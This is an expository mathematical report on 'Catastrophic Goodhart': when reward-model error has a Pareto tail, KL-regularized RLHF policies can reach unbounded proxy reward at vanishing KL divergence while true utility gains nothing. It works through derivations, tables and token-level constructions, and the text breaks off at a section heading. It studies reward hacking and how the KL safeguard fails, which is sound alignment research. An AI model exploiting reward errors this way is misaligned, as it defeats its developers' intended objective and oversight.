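# Vanishing true gain from KL-regularized optimization when reward error has a Pareto tail

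## What is being optimized, and what are KL regularization and a Pareto tail?

Suppose a reward measures what its designers want with some error, and the error has a power-law tail. Then some policies score arbitrarily high on the reward while staying arbitrarily close, in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, to the policy that training started from. If extreme values of what the designers want are rare enough, those policies achieve no more of it in the limit than the starting policy did.

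*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general form of this and named the outcome after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" is slightly misleading, because it means here that optimization produces none of the intended improvement, and the policy can still be as good as it was at the start.

The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a very common way to turn a language model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. Developers collect human judgements of the model's outputs, fit a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from limited data and fallible people, so its scores are always somewhat wrong, and training hard on them can teach the language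 model to exploit the errors. The usual safeguard is to penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point, in the hope that the reward model's errors stay small on text similar to its training data.

### Proxy reward, error and true gain

A policy assigns a probability to each possible output. For simplicity, each output here is a whole text. The base policy, π0, is the model before optimization, and π is any policy that optimization might produce.

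Every output has a true utility V, which is what the designers want, and a proxy reward U, which is what the training process can measure. Kwa and colleagues define the error X as the difference between the two, so that

U = V + X

holds automatically. Nothing in this definition makes X independent of V, or gives it an average of zero. Once a policy generates the outputs at random, U, V and X become random variables. E0 stands for an average under the base policy and Eπ for an average under π. The true gain is Eπ[V] − E0[V]. The rise in expected proxy reward is the true gain plus the rise in expected error, and the training process sees only the sum.

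The distribution of X depends on both the reward model and the base policy. A reward model may give absurdly high scores to certain strings of gibberish, but these scores affect the tail of X only to the extent that the base policy generates those strings.

### KL divergence

The KL divergence of π from π0 is the expected log ratio of new to old probabilities, with the expectation under the new policy:

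KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π0(y)], summed over outputs y.

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when the two policies agree, and infinite if π ever produces something that π0 never would. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the log ratios of the tokens add up to the log ratio of the whole text, so we can treat a text as a single output without changing the divergence.

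Take a base policy with two possible answers, an ordinary one with probability 0.99 and an odd one with probability 0.01. Training raises the odd answer to 0.1. Then

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.0858 + 0.2303 = 0.1445 nats.

Suppose both answers have a true utility of 1, and the reward model scores the ordinary answer correctly but overrates the odd one by 100. Expected proxy reward rises from 2 to 11, but the true gain is zero because the two answers are equally good.

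Suppose instead that the odd answer is a hundred times rarer, and training raises its probability from 0.0001 to 0.001. The ratio is still tenfold, but the divergence falls to 0.0014 nats, about a hundredth of what it was. If the reward model overrates this answer by 10,000, a hundred times the earlier error, expected proxy reward again rises from 2 to 11. The same proxy gain then requires only about a hundredth of the divergence. Whether errors under a base policy grow roughly this fast as answers get rarer depends on the tail of X.

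There are two standard ways of putting KL divergence to work:

- A **KL penalty** means maximizing Eπ[U] − β KL(π‖π0), with β held fixed. The number β is the price of one nat in units of proxy reward.
- A **KL budget** means maximizing Eπ[U] among the policies whose divergence from π0 is at most d.

Kwa and colleagues point out that developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty act much like a budget.

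### Light, heavy and Pareto tails

The upper tail of a distribution is the chance P(X > x) of exceeding x, for large x. By convention, a tail is judged heavy or light by comparison with exponential distributions. Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022), in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call X heavy-tailed if, for every μ > 0, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows. Equivalently, X is heavy-tailed exactly when the expected value of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0. Otherwise X is light-tailed, and some decaying exponential bounds its upper tail. Exponential and normal distributions are both light-tailed. The definition doesn't restrict the lower tail, so a light-tailed variable can still take very negative values fairly often.

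Heavy tails differ a good deal among themselves. A tail that falls like e^(−√x) is heavy, and so is that of a lognormal variable (one whose logarithm is normal), yet both eventually drop below every power of x. The distributions that matter most here drop like a power. X has a regularly varying tail with tail index α if

P(X > x) = x^(−α) L(x),

where L is slowly varying, meaning that L(cx)/L(x) tends to 1 for every fixed c > 0. Constants and logarithms vary slowly in this sense. The Pareto distribution is the plain case: above some minimum value m, the chance of exceeding x is exactly (x/m)^(−α). Student's t-distribution with α degrees of freedom also has tail index α. A smaller index means a heavier tail.

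The table takes m = 1 for both Pareto distributions and an exponential distribution with mean 1.

| Chance of exceeding | Exponential | Pareto, α = 3 | Pareto, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The exponential column uses a smaller mean than the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, whose mean is 3. If we raise the exponential's mean to 3, its chance of exceeding 10 becomes 0.036, slightly above the Pareto figure, but its chance of exceeding 100 is still only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

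To make X a hundred times less likely to exceed a threshold, the threshold must be about 21.5 times higher under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, and 4.6 times higher with α = 3. Under an exponential distribution, it must rise by a fixed amount, 4.6 times the mean, regardless of where it started. Both Pareto increases are smaller than the hundredfold growth in error in the two-answer example. The policies behind the result compensate by multiplying the rare outputs' probability by a larger factor, which enters the KL divergence only through its logarithm.

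The tail index α also determines which averages are finite. Hazra (2011) notes in *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* that, for a nonnegative variable X, the expected value of X^b is finite when b is below α and infinite when b is above it. With α = 1.5 the error has a finite mean and an infinite variance, while with α = 3 both are finite. The interesting range is α above 1, because a Pareto error with α of 1 or less has an infinite mean, which would make expected proxy reward infinite before any training (leaving aside a V that somehow cancels it).

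An exact power law is an idealization for a language model. Only finitely many texts fit within a given length, so any reward on them has a largest value and is, strictly speaking, light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

### The mean above a threshold

One property of Pareto tails does most of the work in the derivations that follow. Let X be Pareto with α > 1, and consider only the outputs on which X exceeds some threshold t, at or above the minimum value. For x above t,

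P(X > x given X > t) = (x/m)^(−α) / (t/m)^(−α) = (x/t)^(−α).

The minimum m cancels. What is left is again a Pareto distribution with the same index, now starting at t. Its mean is t plus the area under its tail:

E[X given X > t] = t + ∫ₜ^∞ (x/t)^(−α) dx = t + t/(α − 1) = tα/(α − 1).

Outputs above t average 1.5t when α = 3, 3t when α = 1.5, and 11t when α = 1.1, so under a Pareto tail the average excess over the threshold t grows in proportion to t. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, outputs above t average t + 1, so the average excess is 1 at every threshold.

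For regularly varying tails, the formula holds in the limit as t grows. Hazra's version of Karamata's theorem for distributions implies that t P(X > t), divided by the part of the mean of X that comes from values above t, tends to (α − 1)/α. (The thesis prints this limit with the wrong sign; it must be positive because both quantities are.) It follows that the ratio of the mean of X given X > t to tα/(α − 1) tends to 1.

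The mean above t can converge slowly to its limiting form. For example, the tail x^(−3)(1 + ln x) for x ≥ 1 has index 3 and a logarithmic slowly varying part. Direct integration, calculated for this report, gives a mean above t of 1.545t at t = 100 and 1.517t at t = 1,000,000, compared with a limiting value of 1.5t. For a tail like this, the limiting formula is already a good approximation at t = 100.

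The training process acts on U, but the tail assumption concerns X. If P(|V| > x) becomes negligible compared with P(X > x) as x grows, then U has the same tail index as X, and in fact the same tail to leading order. To see this, note that U can exceed x only if X exceeds (1 − ε)x or V exceeds εx, and the second event contributes almost nothing when x is large. A matching lower bound uses (1 + ε)x, and letting ε shrink to zero shows that P(U > x) and P(X > x) agree to leading order. Jessen and Mikosch (2006), in *Regularly Varying Functions*, prove a version of this for variables with two tails, without assuming that the two terms are independent.

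For example, suppose X is Pareto with α = 1.5 and minimum 1, and V is exponential with mean 1 and independent of X. Then U exceeds 100 with probability 0.001015, compared with 0.001 for X alone.

The condition must cover both tails of V. If V were equal to −X, U would be zero for every output and have no tail. The condition excludes this case because V would then have a tail as heavy as X's, in the opposite direction.

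### Where the result comes from

The argument began with blog posts that Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa published in May 2023, before it involved KL divergence. They modelled optimization as keeping only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and asked what happens to average true utility as the threshold rises. The technical post, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that this average falls back to its value without selection when the error X is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the true utility V has a tail lighter than X's by more than a linear factor. The proof assumes that V and X are independent, which is a strong assumption for a real reward model because its worst errors may well fall on outputs that are unusually good or bad.

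A May 2024 post and a July 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues replaced the selection model with one based on KL divergence. They presented the paper as a poster at NeurIPS that December. The new model let them drop the independence assumption from the main result, which rests on two facts. If proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, policies can have arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence is close to zero cannot raise mean true utility by much. Neither fact requires an assumption about how V and X are related. The paper still assumes independence in its more hopeful theorem, which shows that when error is light-tailed, true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

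The first of those two facts holds for every heavy tail with a finite mean, including lognormal tails. The derivations below cover only power laws, which is a real restriction. But with a power law, the mean above a high threshold is close to a fixed multiple of the threshold, and we can derive how fast the KL divergence and the true gain shrink, not just show that they do.

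## How can expected proxy reward grow without bound while KL goes to zero?

The policies that achieve this nearly match the base policy, except that they produce outputs with extremely high proxy reward slightly more often, though still rarely. Kwa and colleagues use this construction to prove in their Theorem 1 that if proxy reward under the base policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has mean proxy reward above M and KL divergence from the base policy below ε. Their Theorem 3 extends the result to models that generate text one token at a time.

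### Raising the probability above a threshold

Pick a threshold t. Under the base policy, the proxy reward U exceeds t with some small probability q, the base mass. The new policy increases this probability to p, the raised mass. It multiplies the probability of every output above t by one common factor, and the probability of every other output by another:

π(y) = (p/q) π0(y) if U(y) > t,

π(y) = ((1 − p)/(1 − q)) π0(y) if U(y) ≤ t.

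The probabilities of all outputs on the same side of t are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. For example, if one output above t was three times as likely as another, it remains three times as likely.

The log ratio of new to old probability takes just two values. It equals ln(p/q) for outputs above t, which the new policy produces with probability p, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) for the rest. The KL divergence is the average:

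KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The rewards don't appear in this formula, so for given p and q, the divergence is the same whether the outputs above t score just over t or a million times t.

No policy can place probability p above t with a smaller divergence. This follows from the KL chain rule, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) describes as comparing two joint distributions on one variable first, and then on the other given the first. Here the first variable is whether U exceeds t, and comparing the policies on it alone gives the formula above. The remaining term is the average divergence between the policies within each side of t, which can't be negative and is zero here.

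Now take the expected proxy reward. Under the new policy it is p times the mean of U above t plus 1 − p times the mean of U at or below t. The base policy has the same two means with weights q and 1 − q. Subtracting,

Eπ[U] − E0[U] = (p − q)(E0[U given U > t] − E0[U given U ≤ t]).

The new policy moves a probability of p − q from typical outputs at or below t to typical outputs above it. Since E0[U] is itself a weighted average of the two means, we can also write the gain as

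Eπ[U] − E0[U] = (p − q)(E0[U given U > t] − E0[U])/(1 − q),

which is easier to calculate with.

For example, let U be Pareto with α = 3 and minimum 1, and set t = 1,000. Under the base policy, U has mean 1.5, and outputs above the threshold have probability 10⁻⁹ and average 1,500. Raising their probability to 0.001 increases expected proxy reward by 1.498. This makes them a million times more likely, but KL divergence weights the logarithm of that ratio, 13.8, by their new probability of 0.001. Including the other outputs, the total KL divergence is 0.0128 nats.

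### Letting the threshold grow

Kwa and colleagues set p = c/t for a constant c and let t grow. For a Pareto tail with minimum 1, we can compute both limits exactly, which goes a little beyond what they prove.

The base mass is q = t^(−α), and outputs above t average tα/(α − 1). As t grows, the base mass becomes negligible compared with c/t, and the ordinary mean of U becomes negligible compared with t. The proxy gain therefore tends to

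(c/t) × tα/(α − 1) = cα/(α − 1).

For the divergence, the log ratio above the threshold is

ln(p/q) = ln(c/t) + α ln t = (α − 1) ln t + ln c.

The outputs at or below t have become slightly less likely, and they contribute approximately −p. Adding the two contributions gives

KL ≈ (c/t)((α − 1) ln t + ln c − 1),

which goes to zero. With α = 3, c = 1 and t = 1,000, the approximation and the exact formula both give 0.0128. A Pareto minimum m other than 1 subtracts α ln m inside the large brackets. For a regularly varying tail, the slowly varying factor L subtracts ln L(t), which is negligible next to ln t when t is large, and the limit of the proxy gain is the same.

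This works because the average reward above the threshold t grows in proportion to t, while the log ratio grows only like ln t. With α = 3 and c = 1, raising t from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases that average reward a thousandfold but only doubles the log ratio, from 13.8 to 27.6. Both are weighted by c/t, so the reward term approaches a constant while the log-ratio term shrinks like (ln t)/t. The proxy reward gained per nat of KL therefore rises from about 117 to about 56,000.

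The paper's proof covers more than power laws, so instead of the Pareto formula for the mean above t, it uses only the fact that outputs above t average more than t. Kwa and colleagues first shift the reward so that its base mean is zero, which affects neither the divergence nor the gain. A finite mean forces tq to zero, so the mean under the new policy is at least c in the limit. The Pareto value cα/(α − 1) is larger because, under a Pareto tail, outputs above t average well above t.

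They show that the part of the divergence from outputs at or below t vanishes and that the rest is at most (c/t) ln(1/q). A heavy tail decays more slowly than every exponential, so for any a > 0, q is larger than e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then ln(1/q) < at, and the bound is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero.

(There is a small difference in definitions. Kwa and colleagues require e^(at)P(U > t) to tend to infinity for every a > 0, whereas the definition from Nair and colleagues only requires it to be unbounded. Under the broader definition, q > e^(−at) holds for arbitrarily large thresholds but perhaps not for all large ones. That is still enough for the theorem, which needs only one suitable threshold for each M and ε.)

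Suppose we want a proxy gain above M = 100 with a divergence below ε = 0.001, again with α = 3. We first choose c large enough for the gain. With c = 100, the limit is 150. Then we raise t until the divergence is small enough. At t = 10⁷, the raised mass is 10⁻⁵, the gain is 150 to three figures, and the divergence is 0.00036.

### Where an exponential tail breaks the argument

Now let U be exponential with mean 1. The base mass above t is q = e^(−t), and outputs above t have mean reward t + 1. With p = c/t, the proxy gain still tends to c. But ln(1/q) is now t instead of α ln t, so the log ratio grows as fast as the reward, and the KL divergence tends to c instead of zero.

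A better-designed policy can reduce the divergence, but not to zero. Exponential tilting, which multiplies base probabilities by e^(λU) and renormalizes, raises a mean with the smallest divergence. Tilting an exponential distribution with mean 1 produces another exponential distribution, and raising the mean by g takes g − ln(1 + g) nats. Any policy therefore needs at least 0.307 nats for a gain of 1, and the gain goes to zero if the divergence does.

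So whether expected proxy reward can grow without bound while KL goes to zero depends on how ln(1/q) compares with t. The table, calculated here from the exact formulas, shows the effect of a policy that raises P(U > 10,000) to 1 in 10,000, for five base distributions of U.

| Base distribution of U | ln(1/q) | Proxy gain | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3, minimum 1 | 27.6 | 1.50 | 0.0017 |
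| Lognormal, ln U standard normal | 45.6 | 1.12 | 0.0035 |
| Tail e^(−√x) | 100 | 1.02 | 0.0090 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Standard normal | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 1.00 | 5,000 |

The gains are all similar. If we raise the threshold further and keep p = 1/t, the divergence goes to zero for the three heavy tails, stays near 1 for the exponential, and grows without limit for the normal.

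The same dividing line appeared earlier in research on financial risk. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) studies the worst expected loss among all models within a fixed divergence of a reference model. It shows that if the reference model has a heavier than exponential tail, even an arbitrarily small KL divergence allows models whose expected loss is infinite. This is stronger than Theorem 1 because a single distribution has an infinite mean, without letting a threshold grow.

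A mixture of two Pareto distributions, both with minimum 1, shows how this can happen. The reference has α = 3 and the alternative has α = 1. The alternative has an infinite mean, yet its KL divergence from the reference is ln(1/3) + 3 − 1 = 0.90 nats. The divergence is finite because the log ratio of the two densities at x grows like 2 ln x, and ln x has a finite mean under the alternative. A mixture that draws from the alternative with probability 0.001 and from the reference otherwise still has an infinite mean. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence from the reference is at most 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009 nats.

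Kruse and colleagues show that, under mild regularity assumptions, an alternative model has a finite KL divergence from the reference if and only if the negative log density of the reference has a finite average under the alternative. For an exponential reference, this holds exactly when the alternative has a finite mean. For a heavier tail, the negative log density grows more slowly than x, so its average can be finite even when the mean is infinite. They considered this a defect of KL divergence in risk analysis, because an infinite worst-case loss is of no use to a risk manager.

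A threshold isn't essential either. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a procedure picks one of n independent random values. With a small probability ε it picks the largest, and otherwise it picks one at random. The values have the tail e^(−x^θ) with θ between 0 and 1, which is heavy but lighter than any power law. The mutual information between the values and the choice is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their marginals. With ε = c/ln n, this information stays bounded as n grows, but the expected value of the pick grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1).

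In that example the information stays bounded but does not go to zero. It does go to zero if ε = (ln n)^(−s) with s between 1 and 1/θ. The information is then roughly ε ln n = (ln n)^(1 − s), while the expected pick grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − s), which goes to infinity. Such an s exists only because θ is below 1, and there is none in the exponential case, θ = 1.

### Why an unbounded gain needs more than c/t

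For a fixed c, p = c/t gives a finite limit. With α = 3 and c = 1, expected proxy reward rises by at most about 1.5, however high the threshold. In Theorem 1, the proxy gain can exceed any target M because we can choose a larger c for a larger M. For the gain to go to infinity along a single sequence of policies, p must fall more slowly than 1/t but fast enough that p ln t goes to zero.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with p = t^(−0.8). The table compares that choice with p = 1/t for a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and minimum 1. All values come from the exact formulas.

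| t | p = t^(−0.8) | Proxy gain | KL (nats) | Proxy gain if p = 1/t | KL if p = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 2.13 | 0.658 | 1.34 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.0251 | 3.73 | 0.230 | 1.48 | 0.0822 |
| 10³ | 0.00398 | 5.97 | 0.0565 | 1.50 | 0.0128 |
| 10⁶ | 1.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.8 | 4.66 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.50 | 2.66 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁹ | 6.31 × 10⁻⁸ | 94.6 | 2.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.50 | 4.04 × 10⁻⁸ |

With p = t^(−0.8), the gain is close to 1.5t^0.2 for large t and the divergence is close to t^(−0.8)(2.2 ln t − 1). Multiplying the threshold by a thousand multiplies the gain by only about four, and a gain of 1,000 would need a threshold of roughly 10¹⁴. Starting from a threshold of 10³, each thousandfold increase reduces the divergence by a factor of more than a hundred.

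At t = 10⁹, the new policy exceeds the threshold about once in 16 million outputs, while the base policy does so once in 10²⁷. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from outputs that the base policy would in practice never produce and that remain very rare under the new one.

The paper's illustration uses a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom in place of a Pareto distribution. Its upper tail is close to 1.10x^(−3), so the divergences are nearly the same as in the table. With p = 1/t, the mean would converge to 1.5 rather than 1, the value given in the caption, because with a tail index of 3, outputs above t average about 1.5t. This error doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only a limit of at least c.

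### From whole texts to single tokens

So far, the policy has sampled complete texts in a single step. Theorem 3 shows that a model that generates one token at a time can carry out the same reweighting.

Kwa and colleagues treat writing as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. They assume that the current text and the chosen token determine the next text, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold for ordinary RLHF on a single reply.

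Reweighting changes each finished text's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence between the original and reweighted distributions is therefore the same over texts as over rewards, and Theorem 1 applies to both.

Next we need a rule for choosing tokens that produces these texts. The new policy gives each token the probability with which it comes next among reweighted texts that begin the same way. To write this as a formula, let s be the text so far, and let h(s) be the chance that the base policy, continuing from s, finishes with a reward above t. The reweighting multiplies the total probability of all texts beginning with s by

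w(s) = (p/q) h(s) + ((1 − p)/(1 − q))(1 − h(s)).

If sa is the text after adding token a, the new next-token probability is

π(a given s) = π0(a given s) × w(sa)/w(s).

When we multiply these probabilities along a text, each w cancels with the next, apart from the one at the end, which is the weight we wanted for the finished text. (At the start, h equals q and w equals 1.)

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves a closely related formula for making a model write only text that a formal grammar accepts. The next-token probability is the base probability multiplied by the chance that the finished text satisfies the grammar given the token, divided by that chance before the token is chosen. The formula above takes the same form when p = 1, with "scores above t" in place of "satisfies the grammar".

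Suppose a model writes exactly two tokens, each either A or B. Its first token is B with probability 0.1. After an A, it writes A or B with equal probability, and after a B, it writes a second B with probability 0.01. The text BB has a proxy reward of 1,000, and every other text has a reward of 1. If we set the threshold at 500, the base model exceeds it with probability 0.001, and we raise that probability to 0.02.

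| Text | Proxy reward | Base probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.450 | 0.4414 |
| AB | 1 | 0.450 | 0.4414 |
| BA | 1 | 0.099 | 0.0971 |
| BB | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0200 |

Expected proxy reward rises from 2.0 to 21.0. The probabilities in the last two rows sum to 0.117, which is the new probability that the first token is B. After a B, the new policy writes a second B with probability 0.02/0.117 = 0.171, up from 0.01. After an A, the probabilities for the second token don't change, because AA and AB have the same reward and the reweighting multiplied both by the same factor.

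The first token becomes slightly more likely to be B even though it earns no reward by itself. Reweighting each token only by its own immediate reward would leave the first token alone and apply the weights only to the second, giving BB a probability of 0.0171 instead of 0.02. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) proves more generally that when texts are reweighted by an exponential of their reward, reweighting token by token is exact only at the final token, and every earlier token needs a correction for the reward of the possible continuations.

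Computing that correction exactly requires summing over all those continuations, which is intractable for a real language model. The same is true of h(s). Theorem 3 shows that the required next-token probabilities exist, but it doesn't give a practical way to calculate them.

### Adding up the divergence over tokens

It remains to check that the divergence is still small when we measure it token by token, as developers usually do. The chain rule takes care of this. Applied to one token after another, it gives

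KL(π‖π0) = Eπ[Σᵢ KL(π(· given y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π0(· given y₍<ᵢ₎))],

where y₍<ᵢ₎ is the text before token i. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states the same identity for language models, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that training code commonly estimates the divergence of a whole text by breaking it into token-level estimates.

In the two-token example, the divergence at the first token is 0.0016 nats. At the second token it is 0.3377 nats after a B and zero after an A. The new policy starts with B 11.7% of the time, so the second token contributes 0.0395 on average. The total is 0.0411 nats, which matches the direct calculation, 0.02 ln(20) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.999).

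We have to average over beginnings sampled from the new policy. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) notes that, in general, the chain rule samples each beginning from the first distribution in the divergence, which here is π. If we used the base policy's beginnings, B would come first only 10% of the time, and the sum would be 0.0353, which is too low.

Kwa and colleagues state Theorem 3 for a divergence averaged over the tokens of a text rather than summed over the whole text. Every text has at least one token, so the average is never larger than the sum and goes to zero whenever the sum does.

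The result depends on the assumption that nothing outside the model is random. Suppose the reward is a heavy-tailed random number that the model's tokens don't affect. Proxy reward is then heavy-tailed under the base policy, but every policy has the same expected reward. The reweighted distribution over outcomes can still be defined mathematically, but no choice of tokens produces it. The same problem could partly arise when a model works with tools or people and their responses cause the extreme rewards.

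Prompts raise the same issue, because users choose them and the policy does not. The proof builds the text's probability from next-token probabilities alone, so strictly it covers one prompt at a time. The result still holds for a finite set of prompts, because if proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the whole set, it must be heavy-tailed for at least one prompt, and the policy can reweight its answers to that prompt alone. With infinitely many prompts, the heavy tail could come entirely from the prompts. For example, if the reward for prompt number k were k whatever the model answered, changing the answers would not change the reward.

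## Why does the gain in true utility vanish too?

The policies that reach an enormous proxy reward at a tiny KL divergence gain almost no true utility if V is light-tailed. One argument shows this for every policy with a small KL divergence, however V and the error X are related. A second applies only to the threshold policy and assumes that V and X are independent, but it shows that the true gain in that case is far smaller than the first argument's bound.

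Both arguments assume that V has a finite mean and a light upper tail under the base policy.

### The Gibbs variational formula

The first argument uses a general fact about KL divergence. Let g be any function that gives each output a number, and suppose E0[e^g] is finite. Then

ln E0[e^g] = sup { Eπ[g] − KL(π‖π0) },

where the supremum runs over all policies π with a finite divergence from π0. In other words, if we reward a policy with g and charge it one unit per nat, the best net score is ln E0[e^g].

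*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) traces this formula to Gibbs in 1902. It is the dual of a 1975 formula by Donsker and Varadhan, which fixes the two distributions and takes the supremum over g instead. Many papers, including *Information from coincidences* (2026), use the names "Gibbs" and "Donsker-Varadhan" interchangeably for the two formulas.

The proof is short, and the version here follows *On the Injective Norm of Sums of Random Tensors* (2025). Tilt the base policy by g to get a new policy:

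π_g(y) = π0(y) e^(g(y)) / E0[e^g].

The log ratio of π_g to π0 is g(y) − ln E0[e^g]. Take any other policy π, write out its divergence from π_g, and substitute this log ratio:

KL(π‖π_g) = KL(π‖π0) − Eπ[g] + ln E0[e^g].

A KL divergence is never negative, so Eπ[g] − KL(π‖π0) is at most ln E0[e^g]. The two are equal when π = π_g, because the left side is then zero. (If g has an infinite mean under π_g, policies can approach the supremum without reaching it. The bound on true gain needs only the inequality.)

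We can check this with the two-answer example from the start of the report, where the base policy gives the odd answer with probability 0.01. Let g be ln 11 for the odd answer and 0 for the ordinary one. Then E0[e^g] = 0.99 + 0.11 = 1.1, and ln 1.1 = 0.0953. Tilting by g raises the odd answer's probability to 0.11/1.1 = 0.1, which has a divergence of 0.1445 nats. The net score is 0.1 × 2.398 − 0.1445 = 0.0953, which matches ln 1.1. Raising the probability to 0.2 doubles the expected reward but lowers the net score to 0.0509, because the divergence rises to 0.4287 nats.

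### A bound on true gain for every policy

To bound the true gain, choose g = λ(V − E0[V]) for some λ > 0. Write ψ(λ) for ln E0[e^(λ(V − E0[V]))], the log-moment-generating function of V after subtracting its mean. The inequality becomes

λ(Eπ[V] − E0[V]) ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ψ(λ),

and dividing by λ gives

true gain ≤ (KL + ψ(λ))/λ.

This holds for every λ > 0 at which ψ(λ) is finite, and a light upper tail guarantees at least one such λ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same inequality for a general reward.

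The derivation doesn't use X or U, so the policy may have come from optimizing any proxy, and V may depend on the error in any way. The derivation also covers random prompts, which somewhat complicated the construction of high-reward policies. We can treat a prompt and its answer as a single output, and since the policy doesn't affect the prompts, the divergence for the pairs is the average divergence over prompts.

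The inequality still holds if we replace V with U. But when U is heavy-tailed, ψ(λ) is infinite at every λ > 0, so the bound on the proxy gain is infinite.

For a fixed λ, the bound on true gain doesn't go to zero with KL, because the term ψ(λ)/λ remains. We have to shrink λ as well. Let W = V − E0[V]. Since ln z ≤ z − 1,

ψ(λ)/λ ≤ E0[(e^(λW) − 1)/λ].

As λ falls to zero, the quantity inside the average falls steadily to W for every output, so its average falls to E0[W], which is zero. For any ε > 0, we can therefore pick λ small enough that ψ(λ)/λ is at most ε/2. Every policy with a KL divergence of at most λε/2 then has a true gain of at most ε.

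How fast the bound shrinks depends on V. The simplest case is a sub-Gaussian V with scale σ, which means that ψ(λ) ≤ λ²σ²/2, as for a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The bound is then KL/λ + λσ²/2. It is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, where

true gain ≤ σ√(2 KL).

With α = 3, the policies that raise the probability of an error above t to t^(−0.8) have KL divergences of 0.057, 0.00047 and 0.0000028 nats at t = 10³, 10⁶ and 10⁹. Their true gains are therefore at most about 0.34σ, 0.03σ and 0.002σ.

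If V is confined to an interval, it is sub-Gaussian, and σ can be half the interval's width by Hoeffding's inequality (a basic tool in Alquier's 2021 *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*). For example, if V is a quality score between 0 and 1, the gain at 0.057 nats is at most about 0.17.

An exponential V is light-tailed but not sub-Gaussian, and the bound hardly changes. Mroueh gives a version for such tails, σ√(2 KL) + c KL, where c is a second scale parameter. For an exponential V with mean 1, both σ and c are 1, so the bound at 0.0565 nats is 0.393. The largest possible gain in the mean at that divergence is 0.375, which follows from the earlier formula g − ln(1 + g) for the divergence needed to raise the mean by g.

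These bounds scale with the square root of the divergence, so reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the permitted gain only tenfold. A bound that covers every policy can't avoid this, because if V is normal, tilting the base policy by V itself moves the mean of V by exactly σ√(2 KL). That policy, however, selects outputs for their true utility, which the training process can't measure.

The bound uses the divergence of the whole text, whereas Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues uses the average per token, so a small average does not guarantee a small gain. If every text has 1,000 tokens and the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token, the whole text has a divergence of 1 nat, and the bound permits a gain of up to 1.41σ. The threshold policies avoid this problem because their whole-text divergence is small.

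### The original proof

In Theorem 2, Kwa and colleagues claim that if V is light-tailed, its mean is bounded whenever the KL divergence is bounded, and returns to its base value as the divergence goes to zero. Their proof finds the best policy instead of bounding all of them. They use Lagrange multipliers to show that exponential tilting gives the smallest divergence for a given mean. They add that the tilted mean is finite if V is light-tailed, and that the two distributions are identical at zero divergence. The mean's return to its base value then follows, they write, "by a continuity argument".

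They don't spell that argument out, but we can complete it. As the tilt λ rises from zero, the mean of V and the KL divergence both rise continuously from their base values. (If V is constant, the gain is always zero.) A small divergence therefore requires a small λ, which gives a small gain. Any policy that isn't tilted has a smaller gain for the same divergence.

The first claim is harder to prove this way, because there may be no policy that reaches a given mean of V with the smallest divergence. For example, suppose V is never negative and has a density proportional to e^(−x)/(1 + x)³. Tilting by λ = 1 cancels the exponential and leaves the density 2/(1 + x)³, which has mean 1. Any larger λ makes the integral of the tilted density infinite, so tilting can't raise the mean of V above 1. Other policies can reach higher means at a finite divergence, but none of them has the smallest divergence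 for its mean. The Gibbs inequality with λ = 1 avoids this problem, because it limits the gain to KL + ψ(1) whether or not a smallest-divergence policy exists.

### Why losses can be unlimited

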